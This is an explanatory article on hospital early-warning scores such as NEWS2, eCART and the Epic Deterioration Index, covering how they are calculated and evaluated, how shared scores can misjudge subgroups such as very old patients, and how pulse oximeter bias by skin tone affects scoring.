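# Shared and subgroup-aware deterioration risk scores for hospital ward patients: how they work and what would show them to be safe

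## How hospitals score the risk of deterioration on ordinary wards

An early-warning score is a number that hospital staff use to judge how urgently an adult patient needs attention. A nurse or a computer calculates it from vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate, sometimes with blood tests and other records, and staff call for help when it passes a set level. The aim is to catch deterioration, meaning a patient's decline towards death, cardiac arrest or unplanned intensive care. *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2020) reports that 3% to 5% of patients outside intensive care deteriorate, counting deaths and transfers to an intensive care unit (ICU).

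The first early-warning score appeared in 1997, according to the review *Early warning score validation methodologies and performance metrics*. Ten years later, NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, recommended early-warning systems for every adult in an acute hospital.

### Between two rounds of observations

Nobody measures a ward patient's vital signs for most of the day. At each check, a nurse records the patient's pulse, blood pressure, temperature, breathing rate and oxygen level. Under Britain's standard scheme, a patient with normal readings may wait 12 hours for the next check. Between checks, the ward depends on somebody noticing a change.

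Patients often show warning signs before they deteriorate. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) reports that the first abnormal readings appear around 24 hours before ICU transfer or death. But the early signs are slight: a small shift in vital signs, mild confusion, slower replies. Heavy workloads, uneven experience and poor communication between professions make them easy to miss, according to *Development and Validation of a NEWS2-Enhanced Multivariable Prediction Model for Clinical Deterioration* (2025).

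A score helps patients only if staff respond to it, so hospitals pair it with a rapid response team, which British hospitals usually call a critical care outreach team. Its nurses and doctors have intensive-care skills and come to the ward when called. They assess the patient, manage the airway if necessary and help decide whether to move the patient to a unit with closer monitoring. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) recommends that such teams be available at all hours and free of other clinical duties. It also recommends that staff consider the "ceiling of care", meaning whether treatments such as ventilation or resuscitation would still be appropriate for the patient.

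### NEWS2, parameter by parameter

The Royal College of Physicians published the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) in 2012 and its revision, NEWS2, in December 2017. NHS England has endorsed NEWS2 for adults across the health service. Staff score each of six measurements from 0 to 3 and add 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen, for a maximum total of 20.

| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
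|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | ≤8 or ≥25 |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | ≥96 | 94–95 | 92–93 | ≤91 |
| Air or oxygen | Air | – | Oxygen | – |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | ≤90 or ≥220 |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50 or 91–110 | 111–130 | ≤40 or ≥131 |
| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | Newly confused, responsive only to voice or pain, or unresponsive |
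| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0 or 38.1–39.0 | ≥39.1 | ≤35.0 |

Fast breathing is a powerful sign of acute illness because many things cause it, including pain, acid building up in the blood, and sepsis (organ damage from the body's response to infection) that began outside the lungs. Very slow breathing suggests a depressed nervous system. Oxygen saturation, measured by a clip on the finger, reflects both lung and heart function.

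The score adds 2 points for supplemental oxygen, whatever the flow rate. In patients with COVID-19, the need for oxygen could therefore rise quickly while the total score hardly changed. The college's web page *The National Early Warning Score* now advises staff to escalate on any increase in a patient's need for oxygen.

Low or falling blood pressure is usually more worrying than high pressure, because it may mean sepsis, fluid loss or a failing heart. High pressure scores nothing until it reaches 220 mmHg. A fast pulse has many of the same causes as low blood pressure. A slow pulse may just reflect fitness or a beta blocker, but it can also mean heart block or hypothermia. Both high and low temperatures score, since a cold patient with severe sepsis is as worrying as a hot one. New confusion was added to the chart in 2017 and scores 3 by itself. If nobody knows whether the confusion is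 new, staff assume that it is.

The points are partly a matter of judgement. The college's working group compared the weightings in existing scores and adjusted them by clinical opinion, with data from 35,585 acute medical admissions behind the original work. The total then determines how often staff observe the patient and who comes:

| NEWS2 total | Minimum observations | Response |
|---|---|---|
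| 0 | Every 12 hours | Routine monitoring |
| 1–4 | Every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| 3 in any one measurement | Hourly | The ward's medical team reviews the patient urgently |
| 5–6 | Hourly | Urgent assessment by a clinician or team competent in acute illness |
| 7 or more | Continuous | Emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills; possible transfer to high-dependency or intensive care |

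In an invented example, a 68-year-old man had bowel surgery two days ago. At 6 a.m. his observations are normal except for a pulse of 94, so he scores 1 and his next observations are due within six hours. At noon he is breathing 22 times a minute (2 points). His oxygen saturation is 95% (1) on oxygen the nurse has just started (2). His systolic pressure is 108 (1) and his pulse is 104 (1). He is alert and his temperature is 37.9°C, both of which score 0.

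His total is 7, although no single reading scored 3 and a busy nurse might have overlooked any one of them. At this total, the nurse must immediately call the medical team, at specialist registrar (a senior trainee) level or above. A team that includes someone with advanced airway skills makes an emergency assessment, and staff monitor him continuously while they consider a transfer. On room air, the same readings would have scored 5, which requires an urgent assessment and hourly observations. His recent surgery also puts him at risk of infection, and the college wants staff to suspect sepsis in at-risk patients who score 5 or more. Primary Care Notebook's *National Early Warning Score (NEWS)* describes how NICE's November 2025 sepsis guideline uses NEWS2 thresholds in its own grading of risk.

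Staff may escalate care if they are concerned about a patient, whatever the NEWS2 total. NEWS2 is nearly a shared score, meaning one that applies the same rule to all adults. It gives no points for age, sex, ethnicity or chronic illness. However, the Royal College of Physicians excludes pregnant women and under-16s, urges caution after spinal cord injury, and provides a second oxygen scale for patients prone to retaining carbon dioxide.

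The 2017 report gave 2022 as its review date, but the college appears not to have published or announced a successor in 2025 or 2026. The college's web page still described NEWS2 as the latest version in July 2026. Researchers have proposed many modifications, which Riccalton (2025) reviewed in *BMC Medicine*, but none is an official revision.

### Scores that a computer works out

Regression-based scores use weights fitted to past patients' outcomes instead of points chosen by a committee, so risk can rise smoothly rather than in whole-point steps. The Rothman Index, a commercial score, is broadly of this kind. It combines vital signs, nursing assessments and laboratory results, and software updates it as new entries reach the electronic record. Lower values mean sicker patients. Surprisingly, the index leaves out supplemental oxygen, as Edelson, Churpek and colleagues noted in *Early Warning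 Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

The Epic Deterioration Index comes from Epic, a vendor of hospital record systems. Epic's software covered 48% of American acute-care beds in 2022, which made the index the most widely available computerised score. It also draws on vital signs, laboratory results and nursing entries already in the record. In the hospitals that Edelson and colleagues studied, it produced values more often than any other score. By 2024, Epic had not published a peer-reviewed account of how it developed and validated the index.

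eCART, which began at the University of Chicago, is a machine-learned score. Its fifth version, eCARTv5, uses gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. This lets the effect of one measurement depend on the others, which a points chart cannot do. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, trained it on 901,491 admissions with 97 inputs, including age, laboratory values, time of day and trends. The most influential input is the highest breathing rate of the past 24 hours, whereas NEWS2 takes only the current one. Software recalculates the score, on a scale of 0 to 100, at every new observation.

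### How to tell whether a score works

Suppose a score sorts 1,000 ward patients into three bands and assigns each band a predicted risk. Fifty of the patients later deteriorate, a base rate of 5%.

| Band | Patients | Deteriorated | Stayed stable | Predicted risk | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 16 | 24 | 60% | 40% |
| Medium | 110 | 14 | 96 | 13% | 13% |
| Low | 850 | 20 | 830 | 2% | 2% |

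The alarm threshold is the score at which staff must act. If it is set at the medium band, staff respond to 150 patients, of whom 30 deteriorate. Sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients whom the score flags, is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, is 30 out of 150, or 20%. Raising the threshold to the high band doubles PPV to 40% but lowers sensitivity to 32%. The choice between the two depends on how many false alarms a hospital will accept to catch one deteriorating patient, and a measure called net benefit quantifies this trade-off.

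AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen deteriorating patient scores higher than a randomly chosen stable one, with ties counting half. The table contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs. The deteriorating patient is in the higher band in 26,436 of them and in the same band in 18,328, so the AUROC is (26,436 + 18,328 ÷ 2) ÷ 47,500, or about 0.75. Ranking patients at random would give an AUROC of 0.5, and ranking them perfectly would give 1.

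Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. Here it is good in the lower bands but poor in the high band, where the score predicts that 60% of patients will deteriorate and only 40% do. AUROC cannot reveal that error because it depends only on the order of the patients, so halving every predicted risk would leave it at 0.75. NEWS2 points are not probabilities, so calibration can be checked only after someone assigns a risk to each NEWS2 total.

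### Six scores on the same patients

Hospitals long had few direct comparisons to help them choose among these scores. In October 2024, Edelson and colleagues published a large one, covering 362,926 adult stays at the seven hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System between 2019 and 2023. In 4.6% of these stays, the patient died on the ward or moved from it to an ICU. The team tested how well six scores predicted such an event within 24 hours. The six included the original NEWS and an older points chart, the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). To make the alarms comparable, the team set each score's moderate threshold to match the sensitivity of a NEWS of 5 and its high threshold to match the specificity of a NEWS of 7. Specificity is the share of stable observations that raise no alarm.

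| Score | AUROC | Sensitivity, moderate threshold | PPV, moderate threshold | Median warning, high threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | 0.895 | 52.2% | 17.3% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 50.1% | 8.7% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 51.5% | 9.5% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 51.2% | 6.9% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 50.7% | 6.3% | 1 hour |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 43.7% | 8.2% | 5 hours |

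Modest differences in AUROC produce large differences in workload. At the moderate threshold, staff would answer about six eCART alarms for each true one, compared with about sixteen for the Epic index. When alerts are counted by hospital stay, eCART would have alerted on 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS and missed only 66 more deteriorations. NEWS, which can be scored on a paper chart, still did better than two commercial products.

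The Rothman Index's median warning time at the high threshold was zero because the score reached that threshold before the event in only 47.5% of cases, and Edelson and colleagues entered zero hours for the rest. The patients it did flag may have had useful warning.

There are also reasons to be cautious about eCART's win. Edelson holds equity in AgileMD, which markets eCART, and both Edelson and Churpek have patent interests in the score. The researchers also calculated eCART and the points charts afterwards from stored records, whereas clinicians could see the Rothman and Epic scores at the time. If a visible score prompted treatment that prevented an ICU transfer, the analysis would count the score's warning as a false alarm.

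Churpek and colleagues tested eCART in 2025 on 1.77 million past admissions to 21 hospitals. It again outperformed NEWS and MEWS, with an AUROC of 0.834 against 0.766 and 0.704 respectively. When eCART ran live on 205,946 further admissions, its AUROC was 0.828. Much of the drop from 0.895 in the Yale study probably comes from the method, because the 2025 analysis used every observation and the Yale analysis used one random observation per stay. The two studies share some researchers and hospitals, so the later one is not independent confirmation.

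Researchers at Northwell Health pooled external studies of Epic's prediction tools published up to August 2025 and found an AUROC of 0.79 for the deterioration index, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. That is close to the Yale figure. Epic replied that most of those studies had tested first-generation models.

It is less certain that NEWS beats the Epic index. Edelson and colleagues cite three earlier academic studies, and in two of them, from Michigan and Vanderbilt, the Epic index appeared to do better. Those studies defined deterioration differently. The Vanderbilt researchers counted calls to the rapid response team as events, and clinicians who could see the Epic score may have made some of those calls because of it.

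## Why one shared score can misjudge some kinds of patient

Hospital staff respond to a NEWS2 total of 5 in the same way whoever the patient is. That makes sense only if a 5 means about the same risk for everyone. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what that risk depends on:

risk = (b × d) ÷ [(b × d) + (1 − b) × s]

Here *b* is the base rate in the patient's group, *d* is the share of the group's deteriorating patients who have a given reading, and *s* is the share of its stable patients who have it. The reading can be a single measurement or a total score. A shared score turns a reading into the same number for every patient, but *b*, *d* and *s* can all vary between groups.

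Patients with type 2 respiratory failure, whose lungs do not clear enough carbon dioxide, have unusual readings even when stable. *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score* explains that guidelines recommend keeping their oxygen saturation at 88–92%. The original NEWS, however, gave points for anything below 96%, so a patient at 90% scored 3 despite being within the recommended range. The same reading scores 0 on the second oxygen scale in the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017).

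Readings during deterioration can differ too. A beta blocker slows the heart, so a patient taking one may bleed heavily without the fast pulse that would raise the score. Base rates also differ. Patients recovering from a stem cell transplant or upper gut surgery, for example, are more likely to get worse.

In *Personalized Risk Scoring for Critical Care Prognosis using Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (2016), Alaa, Yoon and colleagues argued that the Rothman Index can misjudge some kinds of patient. Its designers fitted it to predict reasonably well for the average patient, without using what the hospital knew about each person at admission. Overestimating risk tires staff with false alarms and wastes resources, and underestimating it makes later treatment less effective. Alaa and colleagues proposed inferring types of patient from the data instead.

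### Three groups, one alarm

Suppose a score catches 60% of deteriorating patients in each of three groups of 1,000. Group A consists of typical ward patients. Group B's stable patients often have abnormal readings, as people with chronic lung disease do. Group C's patients deteriorate more often, as transplant patients might.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
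| Base rate | 4% | 4% | 10% | 6% |
| Deteriorating patients flagged | 24 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 60 of 100 | 108 of 180 |
| Stable patients flagged | 48 of 960 (5%) | 144 of 960 (15%) | 45 of 900 (5%) | 237 of 2,820 (8%) |
| PPV | 33% | 14% | 57% | 31% |
| Risk if not flagged | 1.7% | 1.9% | 4.5% | 2.7% |

The pooled PPV of 31% is close to the PPV for group A but far from those for the other two groups. Staff who answer an alarm in group B find a deteriorating patient one time in seven. Group B accounts for almost half of all alarms but only 22% of the correct ones, so nurses who look after many such patients may reasonably start to distrust the score.

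Group C patients who raise no alarm account for 40 of the 72 missed deteriorations. Their risk of deterioration is 4.5%, which is higher than that of a group A patient who has not yet been scored, so the absence of an alarm in group C should not be very reassuring.

The pooled figure also depends on the mix of patients in the hospital. If there were twice as many group B patients, it would fall to 26%, even though the score would work the same as before for each patient.

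Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of deterioration before the alarm by *d* ÷ *s*, the strength of the evidence. A group A patient starts at 1 to 24. In that group, an alarm is 12 times as common among deteriorating patients as among stable ones (60% against 5%), so it raises the odds to 1 to 2. In group B the ratio is only 4, so an alarm raises the same starting odds to just 1 to 6. Group C has the same ratio as group A, but its patients start at 1 to 9, so an alarm raises their odds to 4 to 3.

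### Equal AUROC, different thresholds

A hospital might check a score by comparing its AUROC across groups. The score could pass this check for groups A and C. AUROC does not depend on the base rate of deterioration, so it will be identical in both groups if their stable patients have the same distribution of scores and their deteriorating patients do too.

The base rate does matter for the alarm threshold. If the hospital will accept four false alarms for each true one, staff should act whenever a patient's risk is at least 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. A group A patient reaches that risk with a score at least 6 times as common among deteriorating patients as among stable ones, while a group C patient needs a score only 2.25 times as common. No single score threshold therefore suits both groups, assuming that a missed deterioration is equally harmful in each group and so is a wasted visit.

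Two groups can also have equal AUROCs when one group's scores are shifted upward. If a chronic condition adds 3 points to every patient in a group, stable or deteriorating, the order of the patients does not change, so neither does the AUROC. But a stable patient who would otherwise score 2 now scores 5, and the ward has to arrange an urgent assessment.

The problem is worse in real lung disease than in this simplified example. On the standard oxygen scale, a patient whose saturation is normally 90% already scores the maximum of 3. If saturation then falls to 80%, the oxygen score cannot rise.

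### Oximeters and skin colour

The discussion so far has assumed that the measurements are correct, but skin pigment can interfere with a pulse oximeter, which estimates the oxygen saturation of arterial blood by shining red and infrared light through the finger. In experiments on live pigs, *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found that pigment made the red-light signal less responsive to changes in oxygen.

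The dangerous error in pulse oximetry is a reassuring reading when the blood is short of oxygen, which doctors call occult hypoxaemia. The evidence closest to ordinary wards comes from American veterans' hospitals. Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues (2022), in *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, compared 30,039 oximeter readings with blood samples taken within ten minutes, all from patients outside intensive care. When the oximeter showed 92% or more, the true saturation was below 88% in 19.6% of pairs from Black patients and 15.6% of pairs from white patients. The gap was still 4 percentage points after adjusting for age, illness and other differences.

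Those rates probably overstate the problem on a typical ward for both groups, because doctors took such blood samples on fewer than 2 in every 1,000 patient-days with an oximeter reading, presumably when they were already worried. Valbuena and colleagues estimated 573,000 extra hidden episodes among Black patients over seven years, but they assumed that patients without a blood sample had the same error rate. The difference between the groups is more convincing than the total, because it was about the same when the team looked only at pairs of readings taken within two minutes of each other.

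Race is a poor substitute for skin tone, so later studies measured skin tone directly. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five models of fingertip oximeter on 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units. At the same true oxygen saturation, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with dark skin than in those with light skin.

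Even a small error in measured oxygen saturation can matter, because many patients are close to a threshold. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, pulse oximeters showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of readings from dark-skinned patients, depending on the oximeter model. The range for light-skinned patients was 1.2% to 26.9%. False alarms were less common in patients with darker skin, as an upward shift in readings would predict. The National Health Service had supplied these oximeters for home use during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the results may not apply to hospital monitors.

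The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) describes a study of 631 intensive care patients in San Francisco. Oximeters there also read higher in dark skin than in light skin, by about half a point, although they usually read too low in every category of skin tone, by a median of 1.7 points. Whether that half point is dangerous depends on the device's usual error, because an oximeter that generally reads low has some margin before it overstates a patient's oxygen level, while one that reads high has none.

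The problem also affects diagnosis outside the ward. In sleep studies, oxygen-based scoring detected roughly 20% fewer breathing events in Black participants than in white ones, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026).

### What a missed low reading does to NEWS2

An invented patient is breathing room air at 22 breaths a minute (2 points) and has a pulse of 96 (1 point). Her true oxygen saturation is 91%, and her other observations are normal.

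| Oximeter shows | Points for saturation | NEWS2 total | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% (correct) | 3 | 6 | Urgent assessment, hourly observations |
| 92–93% | 2 | 5 | Urgent assessment, hourly observations |
| 94–95% | 1 | 4 | Nurse assesses; next observations within 4–6 hours |
| 96% or more | 0 | 3 | Nurse assesses; next observations within 4–6 hours |

An error of 3 points turns an urgent call into a wait of several hours. Individual readings are often off by that much, even though the average difference between skin tones is much smaller. The typical error in the San Francisco study was 3.9 points, by a measure that gives extra weight to large errors.

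The false reading can also keep the patient from scoring another 2 points, which are given for supplementary oxygen. With a correct reading, the nurse might start oxygen, and the total would stay at 6 even after the patient's saturation rose to 94%. With a false reading of 94%, nobody starts oxygen and the total is 4. The letter *A requirement for the use of supplementary oxygen* warns that this could also delay steroids in COVID-19, because guidelines reserved them for patients receiving oxygen.

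Other vital signs may not make up for the pulse oximeter's error. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* examined five American databases. Patients with hidden low oxygen had organ-dysfunction scores similar to other patients' at the time of the blood test but were more likely to die in hospital.

It is harder to show that oximeter bias causes worse outcomes for Black patients. In a study of 24,504 people with COVID-19, *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* found that overestimated readings delayed recognition that Black patients needed treatment. Among patients who did not need treatment on arrival, overestimation was associated with later treatment and more readmissions, regardless of race. The review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*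 found the evidence on unequal harm insufficient for firm conclusions, partly because studies defined outcomes differently.

The error varies with the device and the true saturation, so a fixed correction for skin tone would not solve the problem. Martin and colleagues advise clinicians to rely more on trends than on single readings, particularly in patients with darker skin.

### Slow changes to the rules for oximeters

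In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed stricter testing of pulse oximeters in its draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). In its 2013 guidance, the agency had asked for at least 10 participants. In the draft, it asks for at least 150, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups, according to Healthcare Dive. In October 2026, Taylor reported that the guidance was still a draft and that the agency had made finishing it a second-tier priority for the coming year (*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).

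The international standard changed sooner. Its previous edition required only 10 participants and had no rule about skin tone. The third edition, ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), published in April, requires more participants across the range of skin pigmentation, tightens the limit on overall error and requires manufacturers to test for bias between skin tones.

The test for bias in oximeters may matter most. Martin and colleagues found that the overall error barely changed with skin tone, even where the rate of missed low readings changed several-fold. They also criticised the FDA's draft because it would allow a 1.5-point difference across a wide range of skin tones, as large as the worst they measured. New rules for manufacturers also do not replace the oximeters wards already own.

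### When the record misstates who deteriorated

Researchers build and test scores against recorded outcomes such as transfer to intensive care, which reflects a decision as well as an illness. If the unit is full, a patient who would otherwise have moved there stays on the ward, and if treatment on the ward works, the patient is recorded as stable.

Limits on treatment have a similar effect. A frail 88-year-old may have agreed with her doctors that intensive care would do her more harm than good. If she develops sepsis and recovers on the ward, the record contains no event. Her death would count as an event, but it may have been one that her doctors expected and no alarm could have prevented.

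Suppose patients with the same score have a true 20% risk of deterioration in each of two groups. Doctors transfer 90% of the deteriorating patients in one group to intensive care but only 50% in the other, and the rest recover on the ward. If the records count only transfers as deterioration, the recorded risks are 18% and 10%. A subgroup-aware score fitted to these records would appear well calibrated in both groups, but it would estimate only half the true risk for the patients with less access to intensive care. A shared score would at least give both groups the same estimate.

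Biased instruments can also distort the record. *Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer* (Crooks, West and colleagues, 2022) reports on 748 COVID-19 patients whom a Nottingham hospital moved to intensive care. Just before transfer, the median oxygen saturation measured by oximeter was 94% in every ethnic group. But the median measured from blood samples was 94.4% in white patients, 93.0% in Black and mixed-ethnicity patients and 91.6% in Indian and Pakistani patients. White patients were breathing 26 times a minute on average, compared with 30 or 31 in the other two groups.

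This suggests that some patients from minority groups had to become sicker before staff moved them. The evidence is not conclusive, because the minority groups were small and about a quarter of the blood results were missing. If they did have to become sicker, a score trained to predict transfer within 24 hours would count some of their earlier, already dangerous readings as stable, because their transfers came at a later stage of illness. The difference in breathing rate would not show in NEWS2 scores either, since NEWS2 gives 3 points to any rate of 25 or more.

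Successful treatment can make a correct alarm look false, as may have happened to the visible scores in the Yale comparison. In group A above, staff answered 72 alarms, of which 24 were correct. Suppose prompt treatment prevents 8 of those 24 deteriorations. Only 16 of the 72 alarms are then recorded as correct, so PPV falls from 33% to 22%. Recorded deteriorations drop from 40 to 32, so sensitivity falls from 60% to 50%. The score looks less accurate because it helped staff prevent deteriorations, and this effect will be largest in whichever group staff treat most effectively. Statistical methods can allow for some of this. Alaa and colleagues describe an earlier severity score for septic shock that could handle records interrupted by treatment.

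### When a shared score is good enough

A shared score is adequate when its inputs already carry what the group label would add. Patients with the same readings then have the same risk whichever group they belong to, even if one group deteriorates far more often. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients in each age group:

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorated after abnormal readings | 30 of 100 (30%) | 90 of 300 (30%) |
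| Deteriorated after normal readings | 18 of 900 (2%) | 14 of 700 (2%) |
| Base rate | 4.8% | 10.4% |

Older patients deteriorate twice as often as younger ones, but only because more of them have abnormal readings. Once staff know a patient's readings, also knowing the patient's age doesn't improve their prediction. If the score flags everyone with abnormal readings, its positive predictive value (PPV) is 30% in both groups.

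The score's other error rates still differ by age. It catches 63% of deteriorating younger patients and 87% of deteriorating older ones, and it flags 7% of stable younger patients and 23% of stable older ones. So unequal sensitivity does not prove that a score misjudges a group. A better check is whether patients with the same score deteriorate equally often in each group. For existing scores, the result may depend on whether patients are grouped by age, race or specialty.

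A shared score is more likely to pass the check if it uses richer inputs. For example, eCART uses trends, which can show that an oxygen saturation of 90% is normal for a particular patient. A single set of NEWS2 observations cannot show this. Extra inputs help less when the oximeter is wrong, and passing the check means little if the hospital's records miss more deteriorations in one group than in another.

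Some differences are also too small to matter. If the same score means a 1% risk in one group and a 2% risk in another, and the hospital acts only when the risk reaches 20%, staff would do the same thing for patients in both groups.

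## Which patients existing scores misjudge, and by how much

A shared score can fail a group of patients in how it ranks their risk (AUROC), in its calibration, or in its alarms at the usual threshold. It can do well on one of these measures and badly on another for the same group, so an audit's findings depend on which measure it used.

### Very old patients in emergency departments

The best-documented calibration error concerns patients over 80. In *The Impact of Age on Predictive Performance of National Early Warning Score*, Nissen, Candel and colleagues (2022) tested the original NEWS on adults arriving at emergency departments, 14,809 in Denmark and 50,448 in the Netherlands. They used the Danish patients to estimate the risk of dying in hospital at each NEWS total, then compared those estimates with the deaths among the Dutch patients.

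| Age of Dutch patients | Odds of death, relative to what NEWS implied | AUROC, NEWS alone | AUROC, NEWS plus age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–64 | 0.4 times | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 65–80 | 1.1 times | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Over 80 | 2.0 times | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| All ages | 1.0 times | 0.75 | 0.82 |

For patients over 80, the odds of dying were twice what NEWS implied, and for those under 65 they were less than half what it implied. These ratios follow from the study's calibration intercepts, which have no confidence intervals, but the Danish patients showed nearly the same pattern.

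The error affects predictions of death but not of admission to intensive care. Once the team knew a patient's NEWS, also knowing the patient's age did not help them predict ICU admission. In the Danish hospitals, 6.5% of patients over 80 died, compared with 0.6% of those under 65, but 3.0% and 2.5% entered intensive care. Limits on treatment for the oldest patients may explain the difference.

According to the review *One Score Fits All*, the developers of NEWS left age out because including it barely raised the AUROC. That reasoning does not account for calibration, where age matters most in the Dutch results.

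### When a lower AUROC does not mean a worse score

Adding age to NEWS almost eliminated its underestimate of risk for the over-80s but barely changed their AUROC, which went from 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.70–0.74) to 0.73 (0.71–0.75). Across all ages, the AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.82 (0.81–0.83). The all-ages AUROC includes many easy comparisons, such as between an 85-year-old who died and a 30-year-old who went home. Comparisons among the over-80s are harder because the patients' risks are more alike.

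An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Two wards each have 1,000 patients, of whom 100 deteriorate. The score gives every patient the correct risk.

| | Mixed ward | Frail ward |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk half | 2% risk; 10 of 500 deteriorate | 8% risk; 40 of 500 deteriorate |
| Higher-risk half | 18% risk; 90 of 500 deteriorate | 12% risk; 60 of 500 deteriorate |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.56 |

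The frail ward's AUROC is lower only because its patients' risks are closer together. The score already predicts every patient's risk correctly, so recalibration could not raise the AUROC. Only new information that distinguished the frail patients from one another would help. Without it, alarms will be less useful on the frail ward.

A narrow spread of risk probably does not fully explain how the score performs in the over-80s. Nissen and colleagues also report calibration slopes, which fall below 1 when true risks differ less between patients than the score predicts. For NEWS alone, the slope was 0.74 in the Dutch over-80s and 1.10 in the under-65s. Abnormal vital signs were therefore weaker evidence that a patient would die in the oldest group.

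*Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older* (Covino, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) compared five scores in 50,645 such patients at one emergency department in Rome. Within 24 hours, 2.4% of them died or entered intensive care. NEWS ranked patients by risk best, but the Rapid Emergency Medicine Score (REMS), which was designed for emergency departments, was better calibrated.

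| | NEWS | REMS |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (interquartile range) | 0.782 (0.767–0.798) | 0.752 (0.736–0.768) |
| Calibration slope | 0.950 | 0.997 |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 41.5% (38.8–44.3%) | 33.9% (31.3–36.6%) |
| PPV (95% interval) | 10.1% (9.3–11.0%) | 15.2% (13.9–16.6%) |

The last two rows use thresholds that keep PPV at 10% or more. NEWS caught more deteriorating patients, but REMS raised fewer false alarms.

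REMS's advantage in calibration was small. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted risk and outcome (lower is better), was 0.0220 (0.0208–0.0232), compared with 0.0238 if every patient had been given the same 2.4% risk. Covino and colleagues also converted the scores into risks using these same patients over 80, so their study could not detect the error in the Dutch data, which arises when a hospital applies risks learned from all ages to the very old.

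Within this group, the AUROCs of NEWS, NEWS2 and two other scores fell with age, most steeply after 90. The AUROC of REMS rose with age and exceeded the others in patients over 94.

### Age on the wards

Results are less consistent on wards, where staff score the same patient repeatedly for days, than in emergency departments, where staff score patients on arrival. In *Early warning score adjusted for age to predict the composite outcome*, Shamout, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested how well NEWS predicted death, cardiac arrest or unplanned intensive care admission within 24 hours of an observation. They studied emergency admissions to hospitals in Oxford and Portsmouth.

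| | Oxford | Portsmouth |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 25,407 | 233,632 |
| AUROC, ages 16–45 | 0.763 (0.758–0.768) | 0.836 (0.835–0.838) |
| AUROC, ages 46 and over | 0.836 (0.835–0.837) | 0.830 (0.829–0.830) |
| Younger patients' observations that staff must answer to catch 80% of events | 52% | 30% |

In Oxford, NEWS was much worse at ranking younger patients by risk than older ones, but in Portsmouth there was almost no difference. The Portsmouth result deserves more weight because 290 patients under 40 had an event there, compared with 47 in Oxford. The confidence intervals look precise partly because the researchers treated each patient's many observations as independent.

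Neither hospital's results suggest that NEWS ranks older ward patients badly, but an age band that starts at 46 could hide poor ranking among patients over 80. Shamout and colleagues did not test calibration either, so their results do not show whether NEWS understates older patients' risk of death on a ward.

Some studies of sicker patients did find that scores ranked older patients less accurately. *National Early Warning Score Does Not Accurately Predict Mortality* pooled studies of patients with infections outside intensive care and found an AUROC of 0.63 in those aged 70 or over, compared with 0.72 in younger patients. *Exploring the impact of age on the predictive power* examined 830 patients whom rapid response teams had reviewed at 24 hospitals. NEWS2 ranked those aged 45–54 best. Adding age raised its overall AUROC for death within 30 days from 0.66 (0.62–0.70) to 0.70 (0.65–0.73).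 Ward staff were already worried about all these patients, so the patients' risks probably varied less than on an ordinary ward.

Epic's Deterioration Index may err in the opposite direction from NEWS. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) tested the index on 13,737 patients at eight Midwestern hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. Deterioration meant death, mechanical ventilation or transfer to intensive care. At a single threshold, sensitivity in patients under 60 was 0.56 times that in older patients, but PPV was 1.56 times as high. The index flagged too few younger patients, though those it flagged deteriorated more often than flagged older patients. Its AUROC was higher in the younger group, so the problem was the threshold rather than how the index ranked patients.

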